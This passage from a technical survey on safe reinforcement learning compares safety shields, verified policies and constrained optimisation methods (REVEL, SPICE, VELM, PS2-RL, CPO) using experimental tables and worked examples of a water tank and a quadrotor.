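B is the largest possible size of the return, e is the largest error in the computed β, and β₀ is the value of β at the start. If e is 0.001, p − β₀ is 0.009 and B is 100, the loss is at most 20. If β is exact, there is no loss. Another theorem, for the real system, adds an error term for the width of the ranges, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

The reward theorems require each sequence of abstract states and actions to match only one sequence of concrete states. The tank's cells don't satisfy this requirement, because many levels share a cell. The safety theorem can still apply to such an abstraction, but the reward theorems do not.

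The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety probability whenever the program could build them. With too few samples, the probability ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the limit on one Pacman task, and the shields reduced the reward elsewhere. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently broke the limit. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields came close to one built from the true probabilities. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and even 15 safe episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests.

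The sampling takes place before the shield exists, so the shield cannot make it safe.

### Rebuilding the shield as data arrive

A model can also become wrong after deployment. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) addresses this in simulated traffic-light control. Its abstraction counts the waiting cars on each road up to a cut-off, initially 3, and treats all longer queues alike. A program updates the transition probabilities continuously. After an initial period, every 500 seconds it also raises the cut-off for any road with longer queues and computes a new shield.

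When traffic shifted towards one road, the fixed controller caused long queues. The adaptive shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude when the cut-offs were high enough to represent the queues. Computing a shield took 0.2 seconds with a cut-off of 10 cars per road and 15 seconds with a cut-off of 30.

These shields minimise a long-run average of two penalties, one for the difference in queue length between the two directions and one for overriding the controller. They don't guarantee that a bad state is unreachable. Their learning method also suits averages better than rare dangers, because each new observation multiplies the weight of earlier ones for the same state and action by 0.3. After three more observations, an old one has less than 3% of its original weight. The model therefore adapts quickly, but a rare event soon has little effect on it.

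*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rebuilds a safety shield while the agent learns. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Every 1,000 episodes, it updates its ranges for these probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield permits actions that leave at least a 95% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. If no action meets that threshold, it permits those closest in safety to the safest action.

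A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to relax it. The shield blocks rarely tried actions along with dangerous ones, because both have a high worst-case risk. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions, which removes the shield's guarantee during training.

On a task that offers a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, the final unshielded policy failed in 40% of episodes and the policy with the adaptive shield in none. On a task near a gravity well, the unshielded policy failed in 99% of episodes and the shielded one in about 4%. The adaptive shield reduced the reward on that task from 30.4 to 8.3, while a shield given the true probabilities had a similar failure rate and a reward of 19.9. The adaptive shield was not safer on every task, partly because it could keep the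 agent on a familiar route when a safer one was unexplored.

The results also depend heavily on how far ahead the shield looks.

| Steps ahead | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

The dangerous road is 100 steps long, with a small risk at each step. At the junction, a shield that looks 50 steps ahead lets the agent take this road because the risk within those 50 steps is acceptable. By the time the shield would intervene, the agent can no longer turn back.

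Each new shield also changes the results of the agent's actions. On three of the five tasks, reward fell after shield updates and recovered as the policy adapted. Rebuilding the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the final reward from 6.1 to −10.7 on one task but raised it from 58 to 79 on another, so the best interval has to be found by testing.

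## Measured comparisons and how to choose

In 2020, Anderson and colleagues ran REVEL, CPO and a fixed shield on the same ten control tasks. They also ran DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG has no separate constraint, but its reward included a penalty for each violation, so it could still learn to avoid them.

### Violations on ten control tasks

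In four of the tasks, a car has to reach a destination without breaking a speed limit. In three others, the agent has to avoid an obstacle. The rest are a pendulum with a limit on its angular velocity, a car on cruise control that must not hit the one in front, and a mountain car that must not go over the hill on the wrong side of the valley. Runs lasted from 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives the average number of violations per run over five runs.

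| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 |
| Road, one dimension | 0 | 0 |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| Road with noise, one dimension | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Road with noise, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 |
| Obstacle to one side | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 118.6 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

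CPO and DDPG both violated safety on eight of the ten tasks. CPO had more violations than DDPG on five tasks and fewer on four, so its built-in constraint was not reliably better than DDPG's simple penalty. Anderson and colleagues report no violation counts for REVEL, whose proof rules out violations as long as its model covers the simulator's behavior.

REVEL's safety did not usually reduce its performance. It performed better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two. It was competitive with or better than DDPG on seven.

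REVEL also outperformed the fixed shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on the mountain car and the one-dimensional road with noise. Sample trajectories suggest why. In the task with an obstacle in the way, the fixed-shield agent turned sharply where the shield intervened, while REVEL followed a smooth path. In cruise control, the fixed-shield agent braked first, REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later, and the DDPG and CPO agents crashed.

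### How fair the test was

REVEL started with a hand-built worst-case model of each task and a policy that was already safe. CPO had only a cost signal, so it had to experience violations before it could learn to avoid them. The difference in violations therefore reflects REVEL's prior knowledge as much as the quality of the algorithms. An engineer who has such a model should use it, but the test doesn't show that REVEL would be safer than CPO if REVEL had no such model.

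CPO's cost limit also allowed some violations. Anderson and colleagues lowered the limit from 25, the software's default, to 1, but it applies to the average cost per episode. Each run had at least 1,000 episodes, so CPO could accumulate 1,000 violations and still meet the limit. It had fewer than that on eight of the ten tasks. Its 673 violations in cruise control may therefore reflect what an expected-cost limit permits rather than a failure to enforce it. CPO appears to have exceeded its limit only on the pendulum and the one-dimensional road with noise.

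The comparison with the fixed shield is the fairest in the experiment because both methods had the same model and starting policy. It isolates the benefit of updating the symbolic policy. That benefit was large on two tasks, smaller on two and absent on the other six.

### SPICE: learning the model that REVEL assumes

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2023) describes SPICE, a successor to REVEL that learns its own model and uses weakest preconditions to identify safe actions. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If a program adds 1 to a number, for example, the weakest precondition for a positive result is that the number is greater than −1. SPICE treats the learned model as the program and requires the next five states to be safe. Working backwards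 from the fifth state, it replaces each future state with the model's formula for it, until the condition involves only the current state and the five planned actions. To simplify the calculation, SPICE approximates the model near the current state by a linear function and assumes the worst error within an estimated range. It uses the resulting condition as a shield.

The agent collects ten real episodes with this shield, updates the model, and trains in 70 simulated episodes before collecting more data. It collects the first batch without a shield because it has no model yet.

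Anderson and colleagues ran SPICE nine times on each of REVEL's ten tasks. They compared it with CPO and with a learned safety critic, a neural network that predicts an action's long-term danger and rejects risky actions. The table leaves out the two one-dimensional road tasks, where no method had any violations.

| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
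| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Road with noise, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle to one side | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the way | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Loop around an obstacle | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced violations by 89% on average compared with CPO, which means CPO had about 9.5 times as many. Much of this difference comes from two tasks, the mountain car and the obstacle to one side, where CPO had more than 350 times as many violations as SPICE. On the other six tasks in the table, the average ratio (again a geometric mean) was only 2.8. SPICE's rewards were close to CPO's in most cases.

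The safety critic did better than SPICE on three tasks, possibly because it estimates danger far into the future, while SPICE looks only five steps ahead. But on several tasks, very long horizons caused more violations because the model's errors accumulated, sometimes until no sequence of actions passed the check. SPICE then used a simple backup controller that could not always keep the agent safe.

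Violation counts also depend heavily on the software and settings. On the pendulum, CPO had 9,906 violations in the 2020 test and 1,933 in the 2023 test. Between the same two tests, its count fell from 8,526 to 0 on the one-dimensional road with noise and rose from 3.6 to 2,374 on the mountain car. The 2020 test used a later implementation of CPO with the lowered cost limit, and the 2023 test used the original implementation. Counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the tasks have the same names.

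### VELM: a formula for the dynamics

VELM, an algorithm from 2024, learns the model as an explicit formula. It searches through combinations of operations such as addition, powers and sines for one that fits the recorded transitions, then adds an error margin equal to the formula's largest deviation from the data. Formulas are easier than neural networks to analyse over many steps, so VELM can check a whole episode instead of five steps. It approximates the agent's neural network with a simpler controller that uses a different linear function at each time step, and adjusts this controller until a verifier proves it safe in the learned model. The proof produces a set of reachable states for each step. While the agent explores, a shield lets the network act only if all possible next states lie within one of these sets. Otherwise, the linear controller takes over, as the symbolic policy does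 in REVEL.

VELM was tested on ten tasks, six of them from REVEL's set. Apart from the initial policy, which had no shield, VELM's policies had almost no violations during training. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE and was also safer on every task than a constrained algorithm that combines a learned model with a Lagrangian penalty. VELM's shield also intervened less often. On the cart-pole, it changed 12% of actions, compared with 81% for SPICE. On most tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as an algorithm with no safety constraint. The exception was a seven-variable model of a molecular network, where the shield changed 49% of actions. Learning the model took about 9% of the computing time and building the shields about 28%.

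The tests probably suited VELM, because simulators usually calculate motion from the kind of formula it searches for. Real equipment with friction, wear or delays may not follow a compact formula. The error margin is only as large as the worst deviation recorded so far. If the largest disturbance recorded in the tank is 0.25 metres, the shield allows an action that could raise the level to exactly 10 metres under that disturbance. With a later disturbance of 0.3 metres, the same action would make the tank overflow by 0.05 metres.

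### A backup policy instead of cells

A grid becomes impractical when many variables affect safety. PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), does not divide the state space. It needs a small base set of states around a stable operating point and a simple controller that provably keeps the system in that set. Outside the set, it uses a backup policy whose only task is to bring the system back safely. A state is recoverable if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the base set within a fixed time without passing through an unsafe state.

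At each step, the program simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how the agent's action would change the outcome. If the action would put recovery at risk, the program replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't. It never computes the full set of recoverable states. The backup policy doesn't need its own proof, because the program checks whether the policy can recover from the current state.

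Suppose the tank with the jamming valve has no disturbances, and the backup policy drains it to 5 metres. A simulation starting at 7.5 metres reaches 5 metres, but at 8.5 metres the jammed valve makes recovery impossible. The program therefore limits any action that would raise the level to 8 metres or more. The deletion procedure found the same limit by dividing the tank into cells.

A better backup policy makes more states recoverable and gives the agent more freedom. Yun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train this policy, with a reward based on how quickly it safely reaches the base set. They then train the task policy with the action correction in place.

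The PS2-RL experiments use two tasks whose reference paths leave the safe region by design. In one, a vehicle with three state variables has to stay in its lane. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables has to fly a vertical loop without going above 3 metres. Dividing each of the quadrotor's variables into ten intervals would give a grid of 10 billion cells. The table compares PS2-RL with CPO, an ordinary algorithm with penalties added, and a filter based on a barrier function, which is a formula that marks out a safe region. Each safety figure is based on 10,000 episodes.

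| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
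| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

PS2-RL with a learned backup was safe in every episode and followed the path more closely than any other method with a perfect safety record. The high penalty was almost as safe in these tests, but it provides no proof of safety. CPO's average position error was seven times the loop's radius of 1.5 metres. It had not learned the task, so its result is weak evidence about CPO in general.

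The quadrotor's backup policy took 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and the task policy took almost 13 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls nearly tripled the number of constraints but increased the task policy's training time by only 13%.

The action correction has to stay in place after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from the quadrotor, no episode was safe. A policy trained without the correction and given it only afterwards was always safe but followed the path 41% to 45% less accurately.

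PS2-RL needs a known model without random disturbances, which is a stricter requirement than a worst-case grid has. Its proof therefore does not apply to the ordinary tank. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware as future work.

### The five approaches compared

The table summarises the requirements and guarantees of the main approaches.

| Approach | What must be known beforehand | What is guaranteed, and when | What must stay in place at deployment | Computing cost | Typical failure |
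|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify and accept | The dynamics, with limits on any disturbance | An accepted policy is safe for the start states and number of steps in the proof; no guarantee while training produces it | Nothing, within the limits of the proof | A new proof for each candidate | The verifier runs out of memory or rejects a safe policy |
| Project onto symbolic policies | A worst-case model and a safe symbolic policy | Every action is safe during training and afterwards, within the proof's time limit | The symbolic policy, its invariant and the monitor | High, mostly for new symbolic policies | The symbolic policy needs too many regions |
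| Certified parameters | Labels for unsafe actions, a finite set of states and a safe trained policy | The policy's top-rated actions stay safe on the old task after every update | Nothing, if the agent always takes its top-rated action | One search for a safe box, then cheap clipping | The box contains no good policy for the new task |
| CPO | A cost signal and a limit | Expected cost stays near the limit after each update, in theory | Nothing | Moderate, with no proofs | Rare violations, or a cost above the limit |
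| Worst-case shield | A model of everything that affects safety | Every action is safe from the first step, whatever the policy | The shield | One computation in advance, then a check at each step | It blocks useful actions or hides an unsafe policy |

Anisimov and colleagues sort methods by where they enforce safety. SPICE, VELM and PS2-RL enforce it on individual actions, so they have to stay in place at deployment, like the shields.

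### Choosing a method

Once the engineer has decided whether the constraint tolerates rare violations, four questions narrow the choice. If rare violations are tolerable, an expected-cost limit or a probabilistic shield may be enough.

1. Is there a model that limits what each action can do? If so, all the methods with worst-case proofs remain possible. If the engineer can only label dangerous actions, certified parameters may work, provided that there are finitely many states and the current policy is safe. With nothing but a cost signal, the options are CPO or a learned model with a shield, as in SPICE and VELM. The learned model is likely to cause fewer violations, but neither option guarantees that the first policy is safe.

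2. How many variables affect safety? A grid is practical for one or two variables, and sometimes for three or four if coarse cells are enough. Time also matters. König and colleagues verified about nine times as many steps on the four-variable CartPole as earlier work on tree policies, but they still ran out of memory before 200 steps. With more variables, the engineer can try to split the system into parts or use a backup policy. If the system is too complex for either, CPO can still run, but without a worst-case guarantee.

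3. Are violations during training acceptable? In a simulator they usually are, so the agent can train freely and a verifier can check the result. On real equipment, the agent needs a shield or a method like REVEL from the first step. A fixed shield is the simpler choice. REVEL is worth the extra computation if the fixed shield keeps blocking actions that a better symbolic policy would make safe. Certified parameters are suitable only if the agent doesn't explore at random and the old safety labels still apply.

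4. Can a safety component run alongside the policy? If it can, the shield used in training should stay in place. If there is no room for it, the policy needs its own proof. If the shield is only too slow, it can run just where the proof fails, as in the work of Corsi and colleagues. A decision tree or a network that sees only the current cell is easier to verify than an ordinary network. For later updates, certified parameters can avoid a new proof each time.

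The tank has a known model and only one variable, the water level. If the agent learns on the real tank, a shield with cell edges at 1.3 and 8.7 metres keeps it safe and still allows the best safe threshold. Before copying the policy to a controller without a shield, the engineer has to check that the policy's threshold is between those limits. If that controller keeps learning, the program can clip the threshold to the same range after each update.

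The quadrotor needs a different method because its ten variables are too many for a fine grid. A backup policy is a reasonable choice if a good model and a simple hovering controller are available, the onboard computer can run the correction, and wind has little effect. If strong gusts are possible, the engineer first needs a version of the method that accounts for them.
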